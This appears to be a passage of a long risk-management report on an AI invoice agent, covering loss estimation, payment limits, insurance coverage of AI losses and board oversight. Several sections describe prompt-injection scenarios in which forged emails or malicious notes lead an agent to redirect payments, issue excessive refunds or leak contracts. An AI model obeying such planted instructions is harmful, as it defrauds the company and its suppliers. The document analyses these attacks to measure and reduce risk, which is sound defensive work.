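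The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* extends the steps to agents, but one of its examples contains an arithmetic error. In the example, an agent scans 500 vendors a day and emails them about security problems. One scan in 200 leads to a harmful email, which is 2.5 a day, but the article counts 2.5 a week. At the article's direct cost of $50,000 to $250,000 per email, the corrected rate implies an annual loss of about $46 million to $228 million, while the article gives $6 million to $12 million. The corrected total is so large that it casts doubt on whether every harmful email would cost at least $50,000.

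The article also assumes that having a person click "send" would cut the loss from $12 million to less than $50,000. If that person let through 24 per cent of the bad emails, the best result in Hossain and colleagues' approval experiment, the loss would fall only to about $2.9 million.

### Coloured risk matrices

Such mistakes are at least visible. Many companies instead use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, coloured from green to red. A team can fill one in during a single meeting. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people favour matrices when they have little data, but it argues for numerical ranges.

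*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When more frequent events tend to be less severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

One reason is that each cell covers a wide range of risks. Suppose a cell covers a yearly chance of 10 to 50 per cent and a loss of $100,000 to $1 million. Expected yearly losses within it run from $10,000 to $500,000. The original invoice agent belongs in this cell, and would stay there if the company raised its payment cap from $120,000 to $900,000. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) gives an example from IT security in which scenarios with the same score could differ in risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

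Readers also misinterpret risk matrices. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge research group, reports that members of the public who used a common design got only 7 of 18 comparisons right. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,699 people, in which a matrix was not always better than a short text. Labels such as 1, 5 and 25 helped when each step on the scale was a fivefold increase.

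A risk matrix is good enough for deciding which of a company's fifty agents to examine first, but not for deciding whether a payment limit is worth the extra work it creates for employees.

### What the payment limit changes

With the $5,000 daily limit from the permission review, a fraud that the company detects within three days costs at most $15,000. The expected loss is then at most 20 × 0.02 × $15,000, or $6,000 a year.

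This calculation keeps the success rate at 2 per cent to isolate the effect of the limit. In practice the rate might rise, because a false invoice for $4,800 looks more routine than one for $120,000. A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how far the result moves:

| Success rate | Expected annual loss without the limit | Expected annual loss with the limit, at most |
|---|---|---|
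| 0.1% | $2,400 | $300 |
| 2% | $48,000 | $6,000 |
| 10% | $240,000 | $30,000 |

An enforced limit caps each loss even when the success rate is poorly known. The company expects to lose less at a 10 per cent success rate with the limit than at 2 per cent without it. The assessor knows no more about the model, but the company would now lose much less if the assessor's estimate were wrong.

The bound on the loss depends on how quickly the fraud is detected as well as on the limit. Over 24 days, an undetected fraud could take $120,000 in daily instalments, as much as the single payment in the original estimate. If detection took 30 days, the expected loss at a 2 per cent success rate could reach $60,000 a year, more than without the limit. A company that checks its supplier accounts once a month could therefore lose the whole benefit of the limit. Faster detection is easier to arrange than a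 more resistant model, for example by having someone compare each day's payments with orders and deliveries.

### Losses the limit does not stop

The $15,000 bound fails if an attacker can get around the limit. An attacker using the forgotten service account that the penetration testers found could have redirected genuine payments, including large ones that an employee would release.

Testing the limit reduces this doubt. Srivastava gives an invented example of an agent that issues refunds. Malicious notes lead the model to request excessive refunds in 3 of 20 tests, but a separate program blocks all 60 forced attempts. Srivastava puts the upper bound on the program's failure rate at 6 per cent, using a slightly stricter convention than the earlier formula for clean tests. If the invoice agent's limit failed in 6 per cent of successful attacks, and each failure cost $120,000, the expected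 loss would rise from $6,000 to $8,520. However, an attacker with a reliable way around the limit would reuse it, which would bring the estimate back to at least $48,000.

The employee who releases larger payments can also be fooled. Suppose each successful attack puts a false $120,000 payment on the employee's list, and the employee approves a quarter of these payments, roughly the share in the best case of the approval experiment. This would add $12,000 a year to the estimated loss, twice the maximum for automatic payments.

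The limit does not reduce the risk of leaked contracts. If attackers sent another 20 messages a year to obtain contracts, with the same 2 per cent success rate, a leak costing $15,000 would add another $6,000 to the expected loss. Legal advice alone could cost $15,000 per leak.

Suppliers may also suffer losses if their prices leak or a payment owed to them goes to a criminal. A financial estimate for the company includes these losses only if they lead to claims, fines or lost business for the company. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) criticises FAIR for excluding everything except financial loss. People mostly do use FAIR that way, but the standard also allows non-financial measures. The assessor can describe harm to others next to the dollar figure without inventing a price for it.

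### Why averages mislead

The company will never lose exactly $48,000 in a year under the original assumptions. If the 20 attempts are independent, it has a 67 per cent chance of losing nothing, a 27 per cent chance of losing $120,000 and a 6 per cent chance of losing $240,000 or more.

Now suppose all 20 messages use the same trick, which either works every time or never works. The expected loss is still $48,000, but the company has a 98 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 2 per cent chance of losing $2.4 million. Real attacks probably fall between these cases.

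Agents that share components can fail together. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, warns of correlated losses among organisations that depend on the same model providers, cloud platforms and connectors. Within one company, the invoice, expenses and purchasing agents could all fail in the same week if they use the same model or credential. Adding their expected losses still gives the right average annual loss, but a bad year is much worse than if the agents failed independently.

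Controls can fail together. If a payment limit fails 10 per cent of the time and a fraud alert 20 per cent, multiplying the two rates gives a 2 per cent chance that both fail. But if both controls run on the same server, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent.

Past losses are a poor guide when a few huge events dominate the total. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies that put the "tail index" of cyber losses at 0.6 to 0.7. If the index is α, the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^−α for large x. At 0.65, a loss ten times as large is only about 4.5 times as rare. Each tenfold step therefore adds more to the average than the one before, which makes the average infinite. A real company's losses have a limit, but the calculated average then depends heavily on where the analyst sets that limit.

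Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, found a similar pattern in cyber events that each affect many victims. Events ten times larger were five to seven times less likely. The researchers had to use the number of victims as a stand-in for economic loss, so the exact rate is uncertain.

Srivastava recommends also reporting a "stressed loss", the loss in a stated severe but plausible scenario, without assigning the scenario a probability. If all 20 attacks on the invoice agent succeeded and the limit held, the company would lose at most $300,000 through automatic payments. The finance director does not need to know the success rate to judge whether the company could absorb that loss.

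### Measured and judged inputs

Tucker (2025), in *Analyst's Guide to Cyber Risk Data Sources*, a draft from the FAIR Institute, separates measured data from expert estimates and from values derived from other inputs. For the invoice agent, the assessor can show the difference like this:

| Input | Value | Basis | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile messages a year | 20 | Judgement, helped by mail logs | A count of confirmed attempts, including those found late |
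| Success rate | 2%, range 0.1% to 10% | Judgement, helped by attack tests | Tests with more distinct attacks |
| Daily limit | $5,000 | Measured in the payment system | A new test after every change |
| Detection time | Three days | Judgement | Drills with simulated frauds |
| Loss per success | At most $15,000 | Derived | Better evidence on the limit and detection time |
| Expected annual loss | At most $6,000 | Derived | Better evidence on all the inputs above |

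The number of hostile messages is especially hard to estimate. Counts from mail logs leave out attacks that nobody recognised, and criminals may send more once they learn that an agent pays invoices. Experts can help if they give ranges and reasons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then uses expert judgment to estimate how much AI adds. It represents the experts' uncertainty as distributions and combines them by Monte Carlo simulation. Even with thousands of simulated years, the result can still depend on a few people's opinions, so the report should state how many experts contributed and how far they disagreed.

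A reader who sees only the final figure needs the same information in words: "We expect fraud through automatic payments to cost at most $6,000 a year. We have tested the $5,000 daily limit. The 20 attempts, the 2 per cent success rate and the three days to detection are our judgement. Varying the success rate alone gives maximums from $300 to $30,000. The estimate excludes leaked contracts and payments released by an employee."

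## How insurers assess and cover the risk

The finance director now has an estimate of the losses the invoice agent might cause and wants to pass part of that risk to an insurer. The insurer makes its own estimate, usually without seeing the architecture diagram or the test results, and offers a policy that covers only some kinds of loss. Before relying on the policy, the company needs to know what the insurer understood about the agent and whether the wording covers the ways an agent can fail.

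### How an underwriter decides

A cyber underwriter decides whether to insure a company, at what price and on what terms. The company fills in a questionnaire about its revenue, data and controls, such as how staff log in, how often it makes backups and who confirms changes to bank details. The underwriter usually also uses an external scan, which checks the company's internet-facing systems for old software and exposed login pages without breaking into them.

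The insurer bases the price on what similar companies have cost it, then adjusts for the company's answers and the scan. The policy sets a limit, the most the insurer will pay, and a retention, the part of each loss the company bears. It often sets lower "sublimits" for particular losses, such as payment fraud. It may also set conditions, such as requiring an employee to phone a supplier before changing its bank details. If the company breaks a condition or has given a false answer, the insurer may refuse a claim or cancel the policy.

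Suppose the company's policy has a limit of $5 million, a retention of $25,000 and a sublimit of $250,000 for payment fraud. The loss estimate assumes that the company, using the original agent, suffers an average of 0.4 successful frauds a year at $120,000 each. If the policy covers them, the insurer pays $95,000 of each loss, or $38,000 a year on average. An insurer that aims to spend 60 cents of every premium dollar on claims would charge about $63,000 a year for this risk alone.

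With the $5,000 daily limit, a fraud through automatic payments costs at most $15,000 if the company detects it within three days. That is below the retention, so the insurer pays nothing. The insurer still bears the risk that an employee releases a false $120,000 payment, which happens about once in ten years if the employee approves a quarter of such payments. This costs the insurer $9,500 a year on average, and the same pricing gives a premium of about $16,000. An insurer that trusted these figures would discount the premium by roughly $47,000 a year for the payment limit, but in practice an underwriter has little basis for most of the figures.

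### What insurers ask about agents

Underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the American think tank CSIS.

CyberCube, a company that sells risk analytics to insurers, has published a list of what underwriters need to know. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, ask:

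- how widely the company has deployed AI;
- which connectors to other systems it permits;
- whether a third party set up its AI workflows;
- what governance it has, and whether activity inside the network matches it;
- whether AI supplements employees' work or replaces it.

They also consider it important what a company authorises its agents to do, and give too much autonomy over payments, data or communications as an example of a source of loss. For the invoice agent, an insurer could check some answers but not others:

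| Question | What the insurer can check | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI models does the company use? | Some of them, through an outside scan | What it uses them for |
| What can the agent do without approval? | Permissions exported from the bank and accounting system | That the list includes every credential |
| Is there a cap on automatic payments? | The bank's confirmation, or a test | That nobody will raise the cap |
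| Who confirms new bank details? | The procedure and a sample of call records | That employees follow it when busy |
| Has anyone tried to attack the agent? | The testers' report | That the tested configuration is still in use |

Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can reveal that a company uses Claude, but can't easily reveal what the company uses it for. A company that drafts press releases with the model could look the same in a scan as one that lets it pay suppliers.

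Answers also go out of date. Because companies change their use of AI so quickly, Laux and colleagues expect even well-intentioned answers to be wrong or incomplete. They favour more frequent observation from inside the network, with the company's consent. CyberCube could profit from selling such monitoring, but the problem is real. A company that does not want an insurer watching its network could send dated evidence whenever an agent's permissions change.

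A wrong answer on the insurer's questionnaire can hurt the company more than the insurer. If someone in finance writes that "an employee approves all payments" because this was true before the company started using the agent, the insurer has grounds to contest a later claim. The person who reviewed the agent's permissions should therefore check the questionnaire before anyone signs it.

### What must happen before an insurer pays

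An insurance policy pays only after a particular kind of event, called the trigger. Many cyber policies require a security event such as unauthorised access, but an agent can cause a loss with access it was given. To help insurers work out which policies might respond, Laux and colleagues sort AI losses into six "event families":

- **Media, regulatory and protected information:** the AI's design or use infringes copyright, privacy or other legal rules.
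- **Output generation failure:** the AI produces bad information and a person acts on it.
- **Automated decision failure:** the AI makes a bad decision and carries it out.
- **Physical perils:** a bad decision injures people or damages property.
- **Adversarial exploitation:** attackers use AI to exploit people, or exploit the AI itself.
- **Supply chain and dependency failure:** a model, connector or computing service fails or becomes unavailable.

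CyberCube treats the first three families as new to AI, the last two as extensions of cyber and crime risk, and physical perils as a mix of the two. The framework comes from the company's internal research and illustrates each family with real incidents. It gives no probabilities, and each insurer has to work out which of its own policies cover which family. The invoice agent can produce losses in at least three of the families.

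A forged email leads the original agent to replace a supplier's bank details and pay $90,000 into a fraudster's account. The attacker only writes to an address open to everyone, and the agent logs in with its own valid credential. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats as an open question whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". The company could argue that the fraudster used the agent to operate its accounting system without permission. The insurer could reply that no outsider entered the system.

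Cover for crime or payment fraud looks more promising, but its wording often requires a fraudster to have deceived an employee, and the agent is not an employee. With the new controls, the same fraud would also have to deceive the employee who phones the supplier and the one who releases large payments, so the claim would fit the older wording better.

Even a valid claim may recover little of a large loss. Criminals used faked video of colleagues to get an employee of the engineering firm Arup to make 15 transfers totalling about $25.6 million. A $250,000 sublimit would cover about 1 per cent of that loss. Leung and colleagues add that a policy extension for such "deepfakes" may pay for the response to the fraud, while cover for the stolen money still depends on the wording of the crime insurance.

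In one scenario, a company's AI agent pays a genuine $48,000 invoice twice, and the supplier becomes insolvent before returning the money. Because there was no attacker, neither cover triggered by a security failure nor ordinary crime cover applies. Liability insurance doesn't apply either, because it pays for claims by others and only the company lost money. Laux and colleagues warn that a company whose AI harms it but not its customers may have no cover for its own loss.

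Claims Journal reports that some insurers may classify a costly decision by an agent working as designed as a non-cyber event. The company using the agent could try to recover the money from the agent's vendor, whose errors-and-omissions policy covers claims that its product or service failed, but the vendor's contract may cap what it owes. For duplicate payments, a program that rejects duplicate invoices is far cheaper than trying to recover the money.

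A failure at the model provider makes the model unavailable for four days at the end of the month, and the company spends $30,000 on temporary staff and late fees. Some cyber policies cover interruptions at a supplier, usually after a waiting period of several hours and sometimes only if a security event caused the interruption. With a $25,000 retention, the insurer would pay at most $5,000.

The cause of the outage could matter too. Laux and colleagues say that the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline three days after its release in June 2026, and that the model returned on 1 July after negotiations with the government. An insurer might dispute whether a model withdrawn on government orders has "failed".

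A faulty model update would be worse for the company than an outage. If the model stays available but starts misreading amounts, interruption cover doesn't help, and the overpayments raise the same difficulties as the duplicate invoice.

### Silent cover and exclusions

A policy gives silent cover when its wording neither includes nor excludes a risk, so payment depends on how the wording is interpreted. Insurers had this problem with ordinary cyberattacks. After NotPetya, a destructive attack in 2017, policyholders filed claims under policies not written with cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, then required insurers to explicitly include or exclude cyber risk in property policies by 2020.

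Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson studied the equivalent problem for AI in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which the research organisation RAND published on 16 September 2026. They read policy forms that American insurers had filed with state regulators, along with databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuit records and state laws. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that they found some insurers exclude AI losses, some expressly cover them, and the largest group does neither.

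RAND identified the silent group by elimination, so its data do not distinguish insurers that intend to pay for AI losses under their existing wording from those that have never considered such losses. The filings also cover only the "admitted" market, where states regulate policy forms, so they omit specialist policies sold elsewhere. No insurer had filed a standalone AI policy in the admitted market.

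RAND's other figures concern losses unlike the invoice agent's. Of 249 lawsuits about generative AI, 150 (60 per cent) alleged intellectual property violations or improper training by developers. Of 713 public incidents, 599 (84 per cent) involved misinformation or deepfakes, though RAND cautions that not all of the incidents have been confirmed. A company that pays an invoice twice has little reason to sue anyone or tell the public, so the error is unlikely to appear in either database.

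New exclusion forms from Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, get a lot of attention, but they apply to general liability insurance, not cyber policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of three of them:

| Form | Losses it excludes when they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
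| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Money stolen through the invoice agent is normally none of these. But if the agent wrongly told other companies that a supplier was insolvent, the supplier could sue for defamation, which counts as personal injury in this kind of policy. CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could then remove cover that the company had assumed it had.

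The exclusion forms have been available since January 2026, but insurers choose whether to use them. Verisk's standard wording appears in more than 80 per cent of American property and casualty policies, according to Hinton, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted these exclusions. A lawyer quoted by Jergler expected their use to become clear only as policies came up for renewal.

The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for specialty policies. It applies to the use, development and deployment of AI, as well as employee training and public statements about AI. If shareholders sued the directors over losses from the invoice agent, such an exclusion in the directors' liability policy could leave the directors without cover.

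More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but not all have put them into use (Phillips, 2026, *Viewpoint*). State regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests, according to an April report cited by CSIS. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI losses but does not require it to, so a company has to read its own renewal documents to find out whether its insurer has excluded them.

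### What insurers advertise

Leung and colleagues looked at a wider range of products. They paired 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, existing types of policy and exclusions, giving 1,430 combinations. Three people independently classified each combination using public material such as product pages, regulatory filings and press reports. They used AI models to find sources and resolved disagreements by discussion, leaning towards the more cautious reading.

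| Position, May 2026 | Combinations | Share of those with any position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| Not applicable, or no public position | 969 | – |

The researchers describe the 52.7 per cent as an upper bound. If a product page said the policy covered "hallucination", they counted it as covered without seeing the contract, so the figure does not measure the chance that an insurer will pay. It also gives a small start-up's policy the same weight as a type of cover that thousands of companies hold. Some threats overlap, so one insurer's broad promise can count many times.

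Still, the study helps identify gaps in coverage. No product expressly covered or excluded the "lethal trifecta" that lets outsiders steal data through an agent. The researchers conclude that companies should redesign agents with this weakness before seeking insurance. The invoice agent still has it, and the redesign from the architecture review would remove it.

### Amplified cyber risk, exclusion or a separate policy

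QBE, a large insurer, regards AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Its global head of cyber said in a statement reported by Claims Journal that QBE's cyber policy continues to cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Marsh, an insurance broker, says most cyber insurers are clarifying how their wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. This approach suits a company worried mainly about attackers using AI to steal passwords, but it offers little protection against the duplicate payment, which never becomes a conventional cyber incident.

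The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) also think the alarm is overdone. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that existing liability policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and predict that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They may well be right about claims by injured third parties, but their argument does not extend to money a company loses through its own agent.

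Insurers that exclude AI have a reasonable motive because, as CSIS explains, they cannot see which models a company runs, what it uses them for or whether the controls it describes exist. But a broad exclusion can also remove cover for familiar losses. Phillips warns that an insurer could contest a claim because an AI tool was involved, even if human error was the main cause. Similarly, a thief who used the vendor's forgotten service account would not have needed the invoice agent's model, but the insurer might still argue that the loss arose from an AI product. Marsh's chief executive also expects broad exclusions to cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

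Specialists such as Armilla, Testudo and AIUC sell separate AI policies. Leung and colleagues coded AIUC's public material as covering 44 of the 55 threats and Armilla's as covering 30. But both companies mainly sell liability policies, which may not reimburse a duplicate payment. Munich Re's aiSure was coded as covering only 12 threats, but it backs a specific promise about how well an AI system performs. CSIS puts the highest limits from specialists at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which would be plenty for the invoice agent but not for a large developer facing copyright claims.

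Much of the case for separate AI cover comes from people who sell it. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites an AIUC study which found that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from conventional policies not designed for them. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose business customers may want insurance before they deploy agents, helped write the study. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a push to sell new products. The 90 per cent figure is plausible because separate AI policies are new and rare, but it does not show that large losses are likely.

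Trout, the AIUC research fellow, makes a similar case for AI insurance but notes that the underlying research predates the AIUC role. Insurers such as QBE also have an interest in keeping their cyber customers, and Marsh earns money by arranging policies. Leung and colleagues declare no financial interest in the insurers they studied.

Even if this debate remains unsettled, the company can send its insurer the fraudulent email, the duplicate payment and the faulty model update as written scenarios before renewing its policy, and ask which part of the policy would apply to each and with what retention and sublimit. A broker's reassuring email is not enough, because the outcome of a dispute will depend on the contract. The law firm Fenwick suggests negotiating custom endorsements, or amendments to the policy. One could state that deceiving the agent counts as deceiving an employee. If the insurer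 refuses, the company knows that it bears the risk itself.

### Accumulation through a few model providers

An insurer can afford to pay claims because most of its customers don't have a loss in the same year. Accumulation, where one cause such as a flaw in a widely used AI model leads to many insured losses, can leave the insurer with more claims than it can afford to pay.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2 per cent chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. It expects to pay $2 million. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $4 million. If all 1,000 companies depend on one model and a single flaw causes every loss, the expected cost is still $2 million, but the insurer has a 2 per cent chance of paying $100 million and would need far more capital.

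Hinton reports that RAND describes several ways this could happen. One attack may work against many AI systems, or a shared provider may fail. AI may also make existing cyberattacks more effective. A court ruling may make a common practice unlawful for many companies at once, a possibility insurers could overlook if they model only technical failures.

A model failure, like a hurricane, can cause many claims at once, but Leung and colleagues point out that insurers have no scale for it comparable to their measurements of a storm's path and strength. This makes it hard to design a catastrophe bond, in which investors lose money if a defined disaster occurs, because an outage at a model provider may not correspond closely to insured losses. They also consider shared insurance pools and government support, but expect contracts with model providers and the use of more than one model to come first.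 They found no public product that covered the combined losses of many insurers' customers.

Insurers can limit what they pay for events at a shared provider, and Claims Journal reports that some are discussing exclusions for such events. The company should check for such an exclusion when it renews its policy, because the exclusion could remove cover for the faulty update but not for an isolated fraud. A second model provider would reduce the company's dependence on the first, but only if the agent works with the other model and someone has tested the switch.

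Insurance Insider quotes an executive who expects silent AI cover to be a more profound problem than silent cyber cover, because insurers could "wall [cyber] off". AI is becoming part of ordinary work in every kind of business, so the losses it causes may appear as somewhat more frequent claims across many policies, with no single disaster to prompt a change.

### Whether insurance will make agents safer

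Supporters of AI insurance expect it to encourage better security as well as pay for losses. Charging less to insure a well-controlled agent gives companies a reason to improve their controls, as the $47,000 discount for the invoice agent's payment limit would. As historical examples, CSIS cites the fire insurers who founded the association that still writes American fire codes, and the car insurers who paid for the institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades.

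These precedents depended on insurers being able to tell safer buildings or cars from more dangerous ones. Insurers have very little claims experience with AI agents. As of May 2026, Armilla and AIUC had each been selling their AI policies for less than two years, and none of the specialist products that Leung and colleagues examined had a published loss history. A companion study compared insurance products with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products expressly covered model drift, in which performance declines as conditions change, although the study found no recorded incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. This mismatch suggests that advertised cover does not follow recorded harm, but it does not prove that insurers chose badly, because drift may go unnoticed or unreported.

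The record of cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and CSIS draws two different lessons from it. It says that underwriters' requirements determined corporate cybersecurity practice when federal law covered only a few sectors. It also says that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never built the means to verify companies' controls, so insurers priced risk without getting companies to reduce it. Both can be partly true if insurers persuaded companies to adopt a checklist but rarely confirmed that the controls worked. To show that insurance reduced losses, researchers would need to compare companies that met insurers' requirements with similar companies that did not. CSIS bases its argument on the history of regulation and does not make that comparison.

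Insurance can also weaken a company's incentive to be careful, since the company no longer bears the whole loss. Retentions partly counter this. The invoice company would bear the full loss from any automatic fraud of up to $15,000, so it would still have a reason to check payments daily.

AIUC's study, as summarised in GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, proposes building eight missing components, including shared incident data, standards, catastrophe models and continuous monitoring. It argues that explicit AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. One precedent it cites is the Closed Claims Project, which studied malpractice claims against American anaesthetists to find out what had gone wrong. A similar collection of agent claims would help insurers decide how much each control should affect the premium. But the summary warns that AI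 is changing too fast for traditional actuarial methods, so a claim from an agent built in 2024 may be a poor guide to the risk of one sold in 2027.

For now, insurers are most likely to improve controls that they can verify and that work with any model. An underwriter can ask the bank to confirm the $5,000 cap and check a sample of records of calls about changed bank details. A discount for a model that "resists prompt injection" would be much harder to justify, because the insurer would need to know which attacks the testers tried, how many attempts they made and whether the vendor has since replaced the model.

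## What boards need to see and decide

When an agent can spend money, the board of directors usually decides whether the company should accept the risk of losses its insurer does not cover. The directors answer to the shareholders but do not run the company day to day. The assessor now has an audit report, a permission table, a diagram, test results and a loss estimate, which is far more than a director will read before a meeting.

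The board has to decide how much risk the company will accept, and approve or refuse any use that exceeds that limit. It also has to check that the evidence supports what managers say about the agent.

### Setting the acceptable risk

Many boards declare a "low appetite" for cyber risk, which does not help anyone decide whether a particular agent is acceptable. The invoice company's board could instead adopt three rules:

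- An agent acting alone may lose at most $20,000 in one fraud.
- Expected fraud losses on payments an agent handles may not exceed $50,000 a year.
- Confidential contracts may leave the company only if a person decides to send them.

The original invoice agent could release $120,000 in one payment, so it would have broken the first rule. With the $5,000 daily limit, the most it can lose in one fraud is $15,000, assuming detection within three days. The expected loss is about $18,000 a year, including false payments that an employee releases. The agent therefore meets the first two rules. It breaks the third because one email could still lead it to look up contracts and send them to an outsider.

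Another company might choose different amounts. With rules this specific, managers can work out for themselves which agents need the board's approval.

### Directors' duties

In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors have a duty of oversight known as the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. Shareholders can hold directors liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they consciously ignored its warnings. In 2019, the state's supreme court let a claim proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no process for overseeing food safety before a fatal listeria outbreak. In 2022, a Delaware court rejected a claim over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds. Shareholders complained that the full board had received no report on cybersecurity for about two years,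 but the court ruled that this did not amount to bad faith. Directors who approve an agent on the basis of a flawed paper are therefore unlikely to be held liable under this duty, which requires much less than a careful board would do.

Item 106 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-K requires companies listed in the United States to describe in their annual reports how they manage material cyber risks, how the board oversees those risks and what part management plays. It does not tell boards how to oversee them. A separate rule requires a company to report a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind or narrow both rules. According to freewritings.law, they argue that a standalone requirement gives one kind of risk too much weight. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on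 Reforming Regulation S K* (2026) adds that their members already report incidents to banking regulators and other agencies. A listed company should check whether the SEC has changed the rules before drafting its next report.

EU law gives directors more specific tasks. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. The management body must approve the organisation's security measures, oversee them and undergo training, and its members can be liable for breaches of the rules. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but many missed the deadline, so a company has to check the law in each country where it operates. DORA, a regulation for banks, insurers and other financial firms, has applied directly since 17 January 2025. It makes the management body ultimately responsible for managing technology risk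 and for deciding how much of it the firm will tolerate. If the invoice company were a bank, its board would also have to approve its policy for buying services such as the agent.

The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest of these texts to describing the board's work on an agent, though it is voluntary, as techUK's *Government publishes Cyber Governance Code of Practice* notes. Under the code, directors should define the risk appetite, make sure risk assessments keep up with changes in technology, and improve their own knowledge through training. They should also require formal reports at least quarterly and agree a tolerance for each measure in them. The UK government justifies the code by saying that boards often have "little to no meaningful oversight" of the technology behind operations such as invoicing.

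Britain may soon add binding rules through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would strengthen the duties of regulated organisations, including data centre operators and managed service providers. SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* reports that some members of the House of Lords want senior executives to be personally liable. The government prefers fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of turnover, with later regulations on board-level governance. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives 7 December as the date of its return to the Lords.

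Sixty organisations have signed a government pledge that includes making cybersecurity a board-level priority. SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) reports that nobody enforces it.

### What boards do in practice

Boards discuss AI more than they used to. In Deloitte's survey *Governance of AI* (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025), 31 per cent of respondents said AI was not on the board agenda, down from 45 per cent in the previous edition. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* by NACD, the American directors' institute, which had about 200 participants, more than 62 per cent of directors said they set aside time for the full board to discuss AI.

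Company filings show a similar change. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 83 per cent in 2025. This is weak evidence of oversight, because a company can disclose the risk without its board examining any agents. The share of directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5 per cent in 2021 to 2.7 per cent in 2025. In the group's separate survey of 130 executives, 23 per cent called their board highly fluent in AI.

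*Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the British government's technology department (DSIT), has the strongest sample, with 2,112 randomly selected businesses questioned between August and December 2025. A board member was responsible for cybersecurity at 31 per cent of them, and at 68 per cent of the 155 large businesses. Only 16 per cent of all businesses had heard of the governance code, compared with 51 per cent of large ones. Among businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24 per cent had any practices for managing its cyber risks. This group includes businesses that had not started using AI, so the figure probably understates the share of actual users with such practices.

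DSIT also asked medium and large businesses what they included in cyber updates to senior managers and directors. Of those that gave updates, 79 per cent covered the management of cyber risk and 61 per cent covered the number of significant attacks detected. The other topics were investment, skills and types of attack. DSIT did not ask whether the updates reported tests of the company's controls, which is what a board would most need to know about an agent. One interviewee at a small firm said its leaders "just want to tell clients we are secure".

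Very little of this research is specifically about agents. In a survey in Asia reported by TechNode Global, 61 per cent of respondents named a lack of governance processes as a risk of agentic AI. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026), with 192 respondents, found gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need. These surveys record what people say about their boards, so they cannot show how often a board has approved an agent without seeing evidence.

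### Figures that look like evidence

Managers often summarise security so that directors can absorb it quickly. One common summary is a maturity score, which rates how well established an organisation's security processes are, usually from 1 to 5. The statements below are invented but typical.

| What managers report | What it can hide | A better question |
|---|---|---|
| "Our maturity score is 3.8 out of 5" | Good backups and staff training can raise the average while nothing controls the agent's outgoing email | What is the most an attacker could do through this agent? |
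| "The vendor has three certificates and a SOC 2 report" | They may not cover the agent as this company has set it up | Which document describes our configuration, and on what date? |
| "We have closed 46 of 48 findings" | The two open ones may be the most serious, and "closed" may mean that a manager accepted the risk | Which are open, and which repairs did the testers retest? |
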